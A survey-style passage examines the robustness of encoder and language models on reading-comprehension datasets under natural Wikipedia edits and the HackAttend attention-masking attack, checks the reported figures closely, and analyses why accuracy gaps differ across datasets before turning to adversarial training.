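*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) uses changes that Wikipedia editors made for their own reasons, whereas all the alterations so far came from a program or from researchers trying to test a model. Wu and colleagues took reading datasets with passages from Wikipedia, searched each article's revision history for a later version of the same paragraph, and swapped it in. They kept a passage only if the new version still contained all the accepted answers to at least one of its questions.

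On the first version of SQuAD, the F1 scores of 16 encoder models fell by only 0.2% to 1.0% of the original score. On the second version, which adds questions that have no answer, they fell by 0.4% to 1.5%.

The team then examined passages where an edit had made at least one encoder answer wrongly. Two annotators, with a third to settle disagreements, judged 86% of 210 such cases still answerable. Spelling corrections, added detail and vandalism were about as common among the harmful edits as among the harmless ones, so the kind of edit made little difference. The position of the edit mattered more. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the cases where a model went wrong, compared with 71.5% of the cases where every model stayed right.

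To see whether newer models share these errors, the team collected the questions that the encoders did worst on after the edits. On the 234 questions from the first version of SQuAD, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, or 17 fewer correct answers. All the other language models lost accuracy, mostly between 6% and 17% of their original score. This is a transferred attack that uses real edits instead of synonym substitutions. Because the team selected questions that had caused errors, the drops overstate how much an ordinary reader's edits would hurt the same models.

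The effects were larger on harder datasets, even without that selection. Across 13 open language models, accuracy fell relative to the original score by an average of 3.9% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), 4.7% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 22.2% on DROP, where many questions require counting or arithmetic. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro conclude that natural edits seriously impair this kind of reasoning.

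Changed answers may account for some of the fall in scores on DROP. Suppose a passage gives the lengths of two field goals as 42 and 35 yards, and the question asks how much longer the first one was. If an editor corrects 42 to 45, the right answer changes from 7 to 10, but the filter would still keep the question if a 7 appeared anywhere in the passage. The annotators checked only cases from SQuAD, where an answer that is still in the text is much more likely to be correct.

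The small drops on SQuAD are still a useful comparison for the searched attacks, which brought BERT-base's accuracy close to zero on DREAM and ReClor. Ordinary rewriting by people who aren't trying to fool a model seems to lower a fine-tuned encoder's accuracy very little on easy questions. The two results are compatible because an attacker tries dozens of versions of each question while an editor makes one, but SQuAD also differs from the multiple-choice datasets in format and difficulty.

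The method works only for passages with a revision history. DREAM's dialogues and most of ReClor's passages come from printed exams, which have none. WikiHow keeps earlier versions of its articles, so researchers could in principle apply the method to the WikiHow half of HellaSwag. However, those contexts are only a few sentences long, and many would have no edits.

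## Masking a small share of a model's attention

The alterations described so far changed the wording of a question, so the right answer might have changed too. HackAttend, an attack by Liong and colleagues, leaves the text alone and instead blocks a few of the links between words inside BERT-base as the model processes a question. The answer key therefore still holds, and any new error comes from the blocked links.

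HackAttend requires much more access to the model than the word attacks, because it uses the model's gradients and overwrites part of the model's computation. Anyone with that much control could change the answer directly, so the attack is not a realistic threat. Liong and colleagues say they aim to understand the model, not to propose a new real-world attack.

### Cells, heads and layers

An encoder updates every token's vector in a series of layers. In each layer, it builds a token's new vector largely from a weighted average over all the tokens in the input. These weights are the cells of the attention matrices, the square tables that HackAttend masks. Row $k$ holds the weights for token $k$.

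A layer contains several such tables, one for each head, and each head has its own learned way of scoring pairs of tokens. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes 144 attention matrices for every input. For a 128-token input, each matrix has 16,384 cells.

To get the weights, the model computes a raw score $s_{kl}$ for each pair of tokens and applies the same function that turns option scores into probabilities:

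$$w_{kl} = \frac{e^{s_{kl}+m_{kl}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{kj}+m_{kj}}}$$

The extra term $m_{kl}$ is the mask. It is 0 for an open cell and minus infinity for a blocked one, which makes the blocked cell's weight exactly zero. Models already use such masks to ignore the padding added to short inputs.

Suppose that in the dialogue about the missed train, the token "later" has raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "hour", "next" and "missed", and gives no weight to any other token. Its attention weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the attacker blocks the link to "hour", the other two weights roughly triple, to 0.73 and 0.27. Dropout, a common training technique, instead discards weights at random without passing their share to other cells, as Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, a forerunner of HackAttend.

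A mask therefore blocks some links and strengthens the others, and either effect could cause an error. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), a study of how irrelevant text lowers the accuracy of language models, separates the two effects by removing a blocked link's contribution without redistributing its weight, and by strengthening the other links without blocking any. Liong and colleagues did not separate them, so some of the errors their mask caused may come from the strengthened links.

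### How the search works

HackAttend works through the model one matrix at a time.

1. It switches off all the heads in one layer, records how far the probability of the right answer falls, and repeats this for every layer. Layers whose loss causes a wrong answer go to the top of the list.
2. It ranks the heads inside the top layer in the same way.
3. In the top head, it ranks the cells by gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in each cell's mask would change the model's error.
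4. It blocks the top 1% of cells and runs the model. If the answer is wrong, the attack has succeeded and stops.
5. Otherwise it moves to the next head and, when the heads run out, to the next layer.

The full search covers 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so it fails if none of its 144 tries succeeds. A half-scale version covers six heads in each of six layers, for a maximum of 36 tries.

The gradient has a blind spot. If $v_l$ is the vector that token $l$ contributes and $o = \sum_l w_l v_l$ is the average the head produces for one token, then

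$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial m_l} = w_l\,(v_l - o).$$

A cell ranks high when it has a large weight and its value differs from the average. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one cell, $o$ is almost equal to that cell's $v_l$ and every other weight is close to zero, so all the gradients in the row are tiny, even though blocking the dominant cell would change the output completely.

This probably explains why Liong and colleagues found heads whose gradients were close to zero everywhere. For those heads, they rank the cells by attention weight instead, which picks out the dominant cell. On ReClor, ranking the cells of every head this way also turned every right answer wrong, but it took 22.8 tries per question instead of 7.3.

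Liong and colleagues illustrate the attack with a negative film review, "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience." When they blocked the link from "A" to "emotional" in one head of the second layer, attention moved to "inconsistent" and BERT-base changed its classification to positive. They explain that the mask hid an emotional cue and left a less informative one. This explanation is hard to accept, because "inconsistent" is the word that makes the review negative, and more attention to it should have helped. Attention weights in one head are evidently a poor guide to how the whole model will use a word.

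### Accuracy after the attack

The table shows accuracy and attack success rates for BERT-base at the 1% setting, in percent.

| Dataset | Clean | Robust, up to 144 tries | Robust, up to 36 tries | Success rate, 144 tries | Success rate, 36 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 98.9 | 91.2 |
| HellaSwag | 39.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
| ReClor | 51.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
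| SST-2 | 93.9 | 67.8 | 83.8 | 27.4 | 10.2 |

On ReClor, the full search turned all 259 right answers wrong, and the half-scale search turned all but one wrong. On HellaSwag, only about four of nearly 4,000 right answers stayed right under the full search. Accuracy fell far less on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, which Liong and colleagues attribute to sentiment depending mostly on local keywords.

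The searches were short, averaging 18.6 tries on DREAM, 8.8 on HellaSwag and 7.3 on ReClor, compared with 123.6 on SST-2. These averages count each failed search as the maximum number of tries. Because the search tries 12 heads before changing layer, most of the attacks on HellaSwag and ReClor probably never left the first layer they tried.

These counts leave out the model runs that rank the layers and heads. On SST-2, a variant that ranked the matrices but chose cells at random failed almost every time and averaged 143.6 tries, so the limit of 144 could not have included the ranking runs. Ranking takes 12 runs for the layers and 12 more for the heads of each layer the search enters. The typical ReClor attack therefore needed about 31 runs and a gradient computation, still well below the 100 to 170 tries of the word attacks.

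### Smaller masks and random masks

Liong and colleagues repeated the full search with masks of 0.1% and 0.01%. They also ran a control that chose the layers, heads and cells at random but kept the 1% share and the 144 tries. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| How the attack chose the cells | DREAM | HellaSwag | ReClor | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient, 1% | 98.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 27.4 |
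| By gradient, 0.1% | 91.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 6.4 |
| By gradient, 0.01% | 72.7 | 92.5 | 84.9 | 6.4 |
| At random, 1% | 61.7 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 0.6 |

Gradient-selected masks did more damage than random masks with a hundred times as many cells. The SST-2 figures are identical at 0.1% and 0.01% because the program always blocks at least one cell. Reviews there average 25 tokens, or about 635 cells, so both shares come to less than one cell.

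Even the random control lowers robust accuracy to about 25% on DREAM, 5% on HellaSwag and 11% on ReClor, all below the accuracy of guessing. So a large part of HackAttend's success comes from having 144 chances to change a fragile answer, rather than from finding the important cells.

The success rates give only a rough idea of how often a single random mask flips a right answer. If tries were independent and every question carried the same risk, a mask that flips 0.7% of right answers would reach DREAM's 61.7% success rate after 144 tries. The corresponding per-mask rates are 1.5% for HellaSwag and 1.0% for ReClor. Some questions are more fragile than others, though. Successful random attacks on DREAM took about 34 tries on average, but would have taken about 61 if every question carried the same risk.

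Liong and colleagues do not report the accuracy after a single random mask, which would show whether a 1% mask is the minor disturbance they describe. The estimates above suggest that one such mask would lower clean accuracy by a point or two at most, if each try starts from an undamaged model.

They also tested the parts of the search separately. Choosing layers and heads at random but cells by gradient gave the same success rates as the full attack, at 98.9%, 99.9% and 100.0%. Ranking layers and heads but choosing cells at random gave about the same rates as the fully random control, at 64.6%, 88.8% and 77.6%. Ranking the layers and heads adds almost nothing once the gradient chooses the cells. On HellaSwag and ReClor it made the search slightly longer, from 8.3 to 8.8 tries and from 5.5 to 7.3, not counting the extra runs.

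One figure in the table above differs from one elsewhere in the same paper. For ReClor at 0.1%, the success rate against the undefended model is 100.0% in the experiments on mask size but 99.6% in a later comparison of defences. The attack had 259 right answers to target, so the difference is one question.

The 99.6% for ReClor may come from the wrong experiment. The comparison of defences lists the undefended model at 99.6% on ReClor and 91.2% on DREAM with a 0.1% mask, exactly matching the half-scale results at 1%. The DREAM figure also appears in the experiments on mask size, but with an average of 36.3 tries instead of the half-scale search's 11.2, so these seem to be separate runs. Two searches with different settings could both reach 91.2% by coincidence. If the match is not a coincidence, the true DREAM figure at 0.1% is presumably between 72.7% and 98.9%, which would not change the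 overall conclusion.

### What 1% means

The 1% limit applies to each attention matrix, and the attacker may try all 144. The total amount blocked depends on whether the attack removes each mask before trying the next. If it does, it never blocks more than 1% of one matrix, or 0.007% of all the attention cells in the model. If the masks accumulate, a failed search ends with 1% of every matrix blocked, and a typical successful search on ReClor ends with about seven matrices masked.

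Liong and colleagues do not make clear whether masks build up across self-attention (SA) matrices or apply to only one at a time. They write that their settings do not imply that all heads are masked at the same time. Yet they average the number of blocked cells over "each perturbed SA matrix", which would be unnecessary if only one matrix were ever perturbed. They also suggest that ranking cells by attention weight takes more tries because it may have to perturb more matrices, which is consistent with masks that build up.

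A bigger problem is that the counts of blocked cells at the 1% setting are too high for inputs of the length Liong and colleagues describe. They measure the size of each mask by its Hamming distance, the number of cells that differ between the original and altered masks, averaged over the matrices they disturbed.

| | DREAM | HellaSwag | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options per question | 3 | 4 | 4 |
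| Average tokens per input | 75.3 | 86.7 | 125.1 |
| 1% of the cells for all options, at the 128-token maximum | 492 | 655 | 655 |
| Blocked cells reported | 611 | 1,222 | 2,151 |
| Tokens per input that the reported count would require | 143 | 175 | 232 |

The third row is a high estimate because it adds together the inputs for all the options and counts every input at the maximum length. The reported counts are still 1.2 to 3.3 times as large.

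The appendix's fine-tuning settings for all four datasets and the statistics on input length both give a maximum of 128 tokens, so longer inputs probably don't explain this. The program may have taken 1% of the square of the options' combined length instead of 1% of the sum of their squared lengths. With the average lengths, that would give about 510 cells on DREAM, 1,203 on HellaSwag and 2,504 on ReClor. The first two are fairly close to the reported counts, but the third is too high, so this is at best a partial explanation.

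If the inputs really stopped at 128 tokens, the attack blocked more than 1% of each attention matrix. The estimated share is 3.3% to 3.4% on ReClor, 1.2% to 3.6% on DREAM, and 1.9% to 4.1% on HellaSwag. ReClor's range is the narrowest because nearly all its inputs are at or near the maximum length.

An understated budget weakens the claim that a 1% mask breaks nearly every answer, but it has little effect on the broader finding that masking a few cells is often enough to break an answer. At the smallest setting, the attack blocked an average of 5.7 cells per matrix on DREAM, 11.5 on HellaSwag and 19.4 on ReClor, counted over all the options. On ReClor, that is about five of some 16,000 cells per option, and the attack still broke 84.9% of the right answers.

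### Which layers break

Liong and colleagues counted how often the attack found its successful mask in each layer. The last layer, the twelfth, came up most often on DREAM, HellaSwag and ReClor, while the layers were about equal on SST-2. The researchers attribute this to the higher layers handling global context and links between distant words.

The count partly reflects the order of the search. The attack starts with the layer that ranks first and stops at its first success, so a layer that usually ranks first will account for most of the successes even if the others are just as easy to break. The control with random layers could have corrected for this, but Liong and colleagues do not report its results by layer.

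The last layer is also structurally vulnerable to a 1% mask, which can cover most or all of the attention cells that affect the score. BERT computes an option's score from the final vector of one token, a marker at the start of the input. In the last layer, only that token's row of the attention matrix can influence the score, because nothing reads the other tokens' vectors afterwards. For an input of 125 tokens, that row is 125 cells out of 15,625, or 0.8%. The gradient is zero for all the other rows, so the ranking puts this row's cells first, and a 1% budget of 156 cells covers the whole row. On an average DREAM input of 75 tokens, the budget of 56 cells covers three quarters of the row.

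This may also explain a disagreement with Wu, Ding and colleagues, who found the bottom layers to be the most vulnerable. They trained a second network to raise BERT's error by masking attention cells in all layers at once, with a penalty for each cell masked. On four tasks, including DREAM, the share of masked cells was highest in the first layers and fell almost steadily towards the top. They reason that the tokens' vectors grow more alike from layer to layer, so it matters less and less which token attends to which.

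But a network that is penalized for every blocked cell has no reason to block rows that cannot affect the score. In the last layer, the remaining rows contain less than 1% of the cells on inputs of more than 100 tokens, so the network would block a low share there even if the layer were very easy to break. The share of cells an attacker chooses to block and the number it needs to block to cause an error are different measures of vulnerability, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the last layer.

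### Attention masks in larger models

Liong and colleagues attacked only BERT-base. They list the restriction to encoders as a limitation and say they lacked the computing resources to include large language models. BERT-base was also one of the weaker encoders, as DeBERTa had come close to human accuracy on HellaSwag two years earlier. A model that answers nearly every question correctly probably has larger margins on most of them, but nobody appears to have run HackAttend on such a model.

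Later work on larger models blocks regions of attention that the researchers choose in advance, without searching for the worst mask. Of this work, *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) uses questions closest to the datasets here. It tested 21 language models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four-option questions about a passage. These models have a built-in mask that lets each token attend only to earlier tokens. If the prompt puts the passage after the options, the option tokens cannot attend to the passage, and the model can compare the two only in the text that follows.

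Ok and Lee measured accuracy with the passage first and with the passage last. In a third condition, they kept the passage first but blocked all option tokens from attending to it. The table gives average accuracy over the 21 models, in percent. LogiQA, a set of civil-service logic questions, is the most similar to ReClor. SciQ contains science exam questions, and RACE has a middle-school and a high-school part.

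| Prompt | LogiQA | SciQ | RACE (middle) | RACE (high) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage first | 39.1 | 94.2 | 74.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 |
| Passage last | 32.9 | 86.9 | 49.6 | 48.8 | 54.5 |
| Passage first, options blocked from it | 30.5 | 60.9 | 39.5 | 38.9 | 42.5 |

Blocking attention between the options and the passage lowered accuracy by almost 27 points on average, so these models depend on that attention. On LogiQA, where they scored 14 points above chance without the block, accuracy fell by 8.6 points.

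Comparing the last two rows is more useful for judging HackAttend. In both, the option tokens cannot draw on the passage, but the artificial mask lowers accuracy by 12 points more than the change of order does. On SciQ the difference is 26 points. Ok and Lee also found that putting the passage last gives nearly the same accuracy as leaving it out, so the mask did more harm than deleting the passage. Missing information can't explain this extra harm. A likelier cause is that the mask puts the model into a state that did not occur in training, which could also explain part of any drop under HackAttend.

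The mask in this experiment was also far larger than 1%. In a 400-token prompt with a 300-token passage and 40 tokens of options, it would block 12,000 of the 80,200 usable cells in each attention matrix, or about 15%.

A random mask applied once does modest damage to larger models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) concerns attention heads that make a model favour material from its prompt even when that material is irrelevant. Switching off these heads, which make up 2% to 4% of the total, lowered accuracy on prompts without irrelevant material by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 4.1 points for the same number of random heads. When the prompt did contain irrelevant material, switching off the targeted heads raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7.9 points in five of the six models. Masking a few heads can evidently help or hurt, depending on what those heads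 do.

In a much larger model, a large mask can have almost no effect. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines why meaningless filler tokens before the answer can improve a model's accuracy. Qwen3-235B solved 70.3% of four-digit multiplication problems after ten worked examples. Blocking the filler tokens from attending to the examples, or to everything before them, changed accuracy by at most one or two points. The benefit seems to be spread over many routes, so blocking one has little effect.

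None of these experiments measures robust accuracy, because each applies one mask without searching for a worse one. A search like HackAttend would also need a new budget on a language model. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 attention matrices, so an attacker who could try each one once would get seven times as many attempts as on BERT-base. The random control shows how much the number of attempts affects the result.

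## Why the gap is so large on these datasets

HackAttend broke nearly all of BERT-base's correct answers on DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag, but only about a quarter on SST-2. BERT-base is much weaker on the first three datasets, and their questions have more options and longer texts. Answering them may also depend more on links between distant words. An attacker with 144 tries can also find faults that a single test would almost never show.

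These causes act on two quantities. One is the margin $M$, the lead of the right option over the best distractor. The other is $d$, the largest reduction in that lead that the attacker can find within the budget. If wrong answers stay wrong, then

$$\text{clean} - \text{robust} = P(0 < M \le d).$$

The gap is the share of questions where the right option leads by a margin $M$ of no more than $d$. Weak models and extra distractors make $M$ smaller, while long inputs, many tries and reliance on attention make $d$ larger.

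*Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses "margin" differently, to mean the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. This margin is roughly the model's lead in score divided by how fast that lead shrinks as the input changes, so a model with a wide lead can still be easy to attack if the lead shrinks quickly.

### Weak models and lucky answers

A model that guesses on many questions has many right answers that it holds only by luck. Suppose, as in the earlier correction for guessing, that a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest among $m$ options. Then

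$$\text{clean} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{lucky share of right answers} = \frac{(1-k)/m}{\text{clean}}.$$

On HellaSwag, BERT-base's 39.6% accuracy gives $k = 19.5\%$. The model guesses on the other 80.5% of questions and gets a quarter of those right, or 20.1% of all questions, so about half of its correct answers are lucky guesses.

The table compares this share with the success rate of random 1% attention masks. Another column uses a less crude model, in which the margins on each dataset follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, centred to match the dataset's clean accuracy. This column shows the share of correct answers that would become wrong if every margin fell by one unit. All figures except the number of options are percentages.

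| Dataset | Options | Clean | Lucky share of right answers | Broken if margins fall by one unit | Broken by random masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 39.6 | 51 | 74 | 88.4 |
| ReClor | 4 | 51.8 | 31 | 67 | 77.9 |
| DREAM | 3 | 64.7 | 27 | 59 | 61.7 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 93.9 | 6.5 | 25 | 0.6 |

The datasets have the same order in all three columns on the right. This is an illustration rather than a finding, because the four datasets differ in many ways and their order would match many other factors too.

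The sizes of the gaps also don't fit the guessing model. Even if the random masks broke every lucky answer on HellaSwag, they must also have broken about three quarters of BERT-base's supposedly known answers. On SST-2, the masks broke fewer than a tenth as many answers as would be lucky under the guessing model. Real models do not divide questions into known and guessed, and a fine-tuned model can give a correct answer with high confidence for a bad reason.

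If the margins follow a bell curve, every margin would have to fall by about 1.1 units on SST-2, 2.8 on DREAM and 3.1 on HellaSwag to match the success of HackAttend's gradient-guided masks. Under these assumptions, low accuracy explains part of the contrast, but the attack must also have pushed the scores nearly three times as far on DREAM and HellaSwag as on SST-2. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on the far tail of the curve, which nobody has measured.

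Some published comparisons support the idea that weaker models lose more. On AdvRACE, Si and colleagues found that more accurate encoders generally lost a smaller proportion of their accuracy. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, found something similar with language models that answer by letter. They tried every order of the options, 24 for a question with four options, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. Three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 scored as follows on MMLU.

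| Model | Clean (%) | Right in every order (%) | Points lost | Share of right answers lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.9 | 6.2 | 34.7 | 85 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.2 | 18.3 | 33.9 | 65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.7 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 49 |

The three models lost almost the same number of points, but the largest lost a much smaller share of its right answers.

A more accurate model is not always harder to attack, though. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, attacked BERT and an older recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had higher clean accuracy (90.5% against 84.4%), but the attack turned 84.5% of its right answers wrong, compared with 76.4% of the older network's. On film reviews, BERT was more robust to the attack than the older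 network.

### More distractors

Every distractor is another way to lose. With several of them, the margin is the smallest of the leads:

$$M = \min_j\,(s_r - s_j).$$

Suppose the right option in the speed-camera question scores 5 and two distractors score 3 and 2, so the margin is 2. Adding a distractor that scores 1 leaves the margin at 2, but adding one that scores 4.5 cuts it to 0.5. An added distractor can never increase the margin for an encoder.

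The attacker also needs only one distractor to score higher than the right answer. If an alteration gave each distractor an independent 20% chance of doing so, the model would still choose the right answer 80% of the time with one distractor, 64% with two and 51% with three. In practice the chances are linked, because an edit that lowers the right answer's score helps all the distractors at once. Extra distractors therefore probably have a smaller effect than these figures suggest.

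Theory and experiments on classifiers with fixed categories also suggest that models become easier to attack as the number of classes grows. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a bound under which small perturbations become more likely to cause errors with more classes, although earlier bounds had suggested the opposite. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) trained image classifiers on increasing numbers of categories and found them easier to attack. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) found the same decline in robustness with the total number of training examples held constant, so thinner training data does not fully explain it. These results apply only loosely to reading tests, because the distractors change with each question, while a category such as "cat" is the same in every image.

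Zong and colleagues come closest to testing this on multiple-choice questions. They removed wrong options from MMLU to leave three and then two options, and searched all the option orders again. The share of correct answers lost had little relation to the number of options. With four, three and two options, it was 85%, 82% and 68% for Llama 2 7B, 38%, 39% and 36% for GPT-3.5, and 52%, 53% and 62% for Vicuna 13B.

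This does not show that distractors are harmless. With two options there is only one other order, and switching to it made 68% of Llama 2 7B's right answers wrong. A model that often picks the same letter regardless of the option beside it would behave this way, so the test probably measures letter preference, which encoders do not have, more than margins.

Researchers could test how distractors affect the attacks by deleting some from DREAM, ReClor and HellaSwag and rerunning the attacks on the same model, but no one appears to have published this. The test would take less computation on an encoder, because removing a distractor leaves the other options' scores unchanged.

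### Many tries

If each try has a probability $p$ of breaking a right answer, and the tries are independent, then after $N$ tries

$$\text{success} = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

The earlier estimates of $p$ for a random mask come from this formula. They were 0.7% on DREAM, 1.5% on HellaSwag and 1.0% on ReClor. On SST-2 the formula gives only about 0.004%. At DREAM's rate, 36 tries would break 21% of correct answers.

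A random mask was over 150 times more likely to break a right answer on DREAM than on SST-2. Repeated tries amplify this difference, but they can't explain why SST-2 fared so much better, because the attacker had 144 tries on both datasets.

The formula also assumes that every question carries the same risk, but successful searches on DREAM are too short for that. Splitting the right answers into two groups fits better. If 63% of them break with probability 2.7% on each try and the rest never break, the success rate after 144 tries is 62% and the average successful attack takes about 34 tries, as in the experiment. A single random mask would then break 1.7% of right answers, more than the simple formula gives.

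For a larger search of 1,000 tries on DREAM, the simple formula predicts that random masks would break 99.9% of right answers, while the two-group model predicts 63%. The tries may also not be independent, because later tries would do more damage if the masks build up.

Word substitution shows a similar contrast between random changes and a search for a successful attack. Yang, Huang and colleagues found a successful attack on 89.9% of the IMDB film reviews that BERT had classified correctly, changing about 4.5 words out of 215 on average. They also sampled 5,000 random versions of each review, replacing up to a quarter of the words with close synonyms. For 90.7% of reviews, BERT classified more than nine in ten of these versions correctly.

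They conclude that such models are usually robust outside an adversarial setting, which seems right. But if BERT gets 99% of a review's random versions right, someone would still have a 76% chance of finding one it gets wrong simply by drawing 144 of them at random.

Similarly, Llama 2 70B answered only 33.2% of the MMLU questions correctly in every order of the options, but its most common answer across the 24 orders was correct on 65.4%, slightly above its clean score. The order affected its worst-case accuracy much more than the accuracy of its typical answer.

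The kind of change matters as well as the number of tries. In *Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues (2018) used MovieQA, a set of five-option questions about film plots. They added ten words to the end of each plot and replaced them one by one with whichever candidate most lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. When the candidates were 20 common English words, two rounds of this search (about 400 tries) lowered one model's accuracy from 76.9% to 73.4%. When the candidates included words from the question and the wrong answers, accuracy fell to 13.6%. Adding the same kinds of words without a search lowered accuracy by half a point, so neither the search nor the misleading words had much effect alone.

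### Longer inputs

When the attack budget is a percentage of the words, the attacker can change more words in a longer text. A 25% limit allows five substitutions in a 20-word sentence and 53 in a 215-word review. Yang, Huang and colleagues applied this limit to two sets of film reviews, MR (single sentences) and IMDB (whole reviews). BERT's clean accuracy was similar on both, at 89.6% and 92.3%, but the attack succeeded on 65% of the MR sentences and 90% of the IMDB reviews.

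Long texts look less robust when an attack can change a fixed share of the words, but more robust when it can change a fixed number, because each word matters less in a long text. The team checked every possible substitution on samples of 200 texts and found that changing up to three words could break 56.5% of the MR sentences but only 38.5% of the IMDB reviews. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) caps one of its attacks at 20 words, so the number of changed words does not keep growing with the length of the text.

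The number of cells in an attention mask grows with the square of the input length, but the damage does not have to grow with it, because the weights in each row of an attention matrix add up to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 1% mask would remove about 1% of the attention at any length. Longer inputs help the attacker when a few cells hold most of the attention, because a larger budget is then more likely to cover all of them.

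Comparing attacks that blocked similar numbers of cells gives a rough check on whether a larger budget explains the gap. On SST-2, masks averaging 9.3 cells broke 27.4% of right answers. On HellaSwag, masks averaging 11.5 cells across all four options broke 92.5%, and on DREAM, masks averaging only 5.7 cells broke 72.7%. A larger budget therefore cannot be the main reason accuracy fell so much more on the three datasets than on SST-2. Length may still matter in another way, since the attack could choose from about 30,000 cells on HellaSwag, compared with about 635 on SST-2.

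### Reliance on attention

Liong and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how much tasks rely on attention. Sentiment classification depends on linguistic features and local keywords, so a model can often classify a review from one word such as "inconsistent". Questions about a story or an argument require the model to connect distant words, which it does through attention.

Experiments on older networks seem to support them. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks with one attention layer on top, then trained them again with every attention weight equal. Accuracy on the SST film reviews fell by 1 point, from 83.4%. On SNLI it fell by 42 points, from 75.7% to about one third, the score expected from guessing. On questions about CNN news articles it fell by 31 points.

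Vashishth and colleagues explain that attention in a one-text task only turns the influence of each word up or down, while in a two-text task it compares one text with the other. This explanation does not extend to BERT, because its words exchange information only through attention. When they shuffled the attention weights in BERT's layers, accuracy fell substantially even on sentiment, a one-text task.

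Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, studied models closer to the ones in the attack experiments. They replaced each attention matrix in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with its average over many texts, so that attention no longer depended on the input, and trained a small classifier on top. For RoBERTa-base, accuracy fell from 91% to 87% on SST-2 and from 78% to 69% on MNLI, another sentence-inference task. Liong and colleagues would predict the larger drop on MNLI, but both drops are small for a model that has lost all input-dependent attention. Across all models and tasks, the average loss was 8% of the original score.

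These results do not contradict HackAttend's near-total success. The new classifier could adapt to the fixed attention, whereas HackAttend searches for the most damaging change to the attention of an already trained model. The six tasks also did not include multiple-choice reading, where Ok and Lee found that blocking the options from the passage lowered the score by 27 points.

Hassid and colleagues also found that better models lost more performance without input-dependent attention. If reliance on attention were the main cause of fragility, we would expect better models to be easier to attack, but on AdvRACE they were generally harder to attack. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because AdvRACE alters the text and not the attention.

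The best evidence that combining texts makes a model fragile comes from the word substitutions. Changing one word broke 71% of the SNLI examples but 20% of the MR sentences. Low accuracy doesn't explain this difference, because BERT's clean accuracy was about 90% on both datasets. Nor does the share of words changed. The edited SNLI sentences average eight words, so one word is about 12% of the text, but changing up to three words in a 20-word MR sentence, or 15%, breaks only 56.5%. However, SNLI has three labels instead of two, and a near-synonym is more likely to change the right answer there. Replacing "dog" with "puppy" doesn't change a review's verdict but can stop one sentence from following from another.

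A good reader should also depend on the text to some degree. Blohm and colleagues found the plot sentence their models attended to most and replaced its most-attended words with random ones. Accuracy fell to about 30% after ten replacements, against 20% for guessing. One of the researchers tried 20 of the altered questions and also did much worse once more than five words had changed, because the information was gone. By contrast, hand-picked synonyms in a quarter of the questions lowered the models' accuracy by less than a percentage point.

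### Separating the causes

The most useful experiment would be to run HackAttend on a strong encoder, such as the DeBERTa model that scored 94.9% on HellaSwag. That is about as accurate as BERT-base is on SST-2, and under the guessing model only 1.8% of DeBERTa's correct answers are lucky. If the attack still broke nearly every answer, BERT-base's weakness could not be the main cause of the gap. If the success rate fell to around SST-2's 27%, small margins would explain most of the gap and the attention hypothesis would be largely unnecessary. An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because DeBERTa also computes attention differently from BERT.

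To test whether DREAM and ReClor are fragile because the model must combine distant parts of the text, researchers could block links between the passage and the options in one condition and links within the passage in another, with the same number of cells and the same total attention weight blocked in both. If the hypothesis is right, the first condition should cause many more errors than the second. Researchers would also need to run the test on two-option versions of the questions, with a fixed number of blocked cells, to rule out extra distractors and text length as causes of the difference.

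## Training models to withstand perturbation

A defence can widen the right option's lead over the best distractor, or it can make that lead shrink less when an attacker alters the input. Adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model on inputs altered to raise its error, is meant to do both. With encoder models, researchers usually alter the embeddings instead of the words, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change an embedding, whereas finding a harmful synonym takes a search.

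### Training on the worst nearby input

Ordinary fine-tuning looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small, where the loss is high if the model gives the right option a low probability. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to the embeddings $x$ of a question with right answer $y$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta) \Big]$$

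Wu and colleagues set the budget $\epsilon$ to 0.1 for every method they compared. They also trained on the unaltered question, giving it the same weight as the altered one.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a network like BERT, so the training program approximates it.

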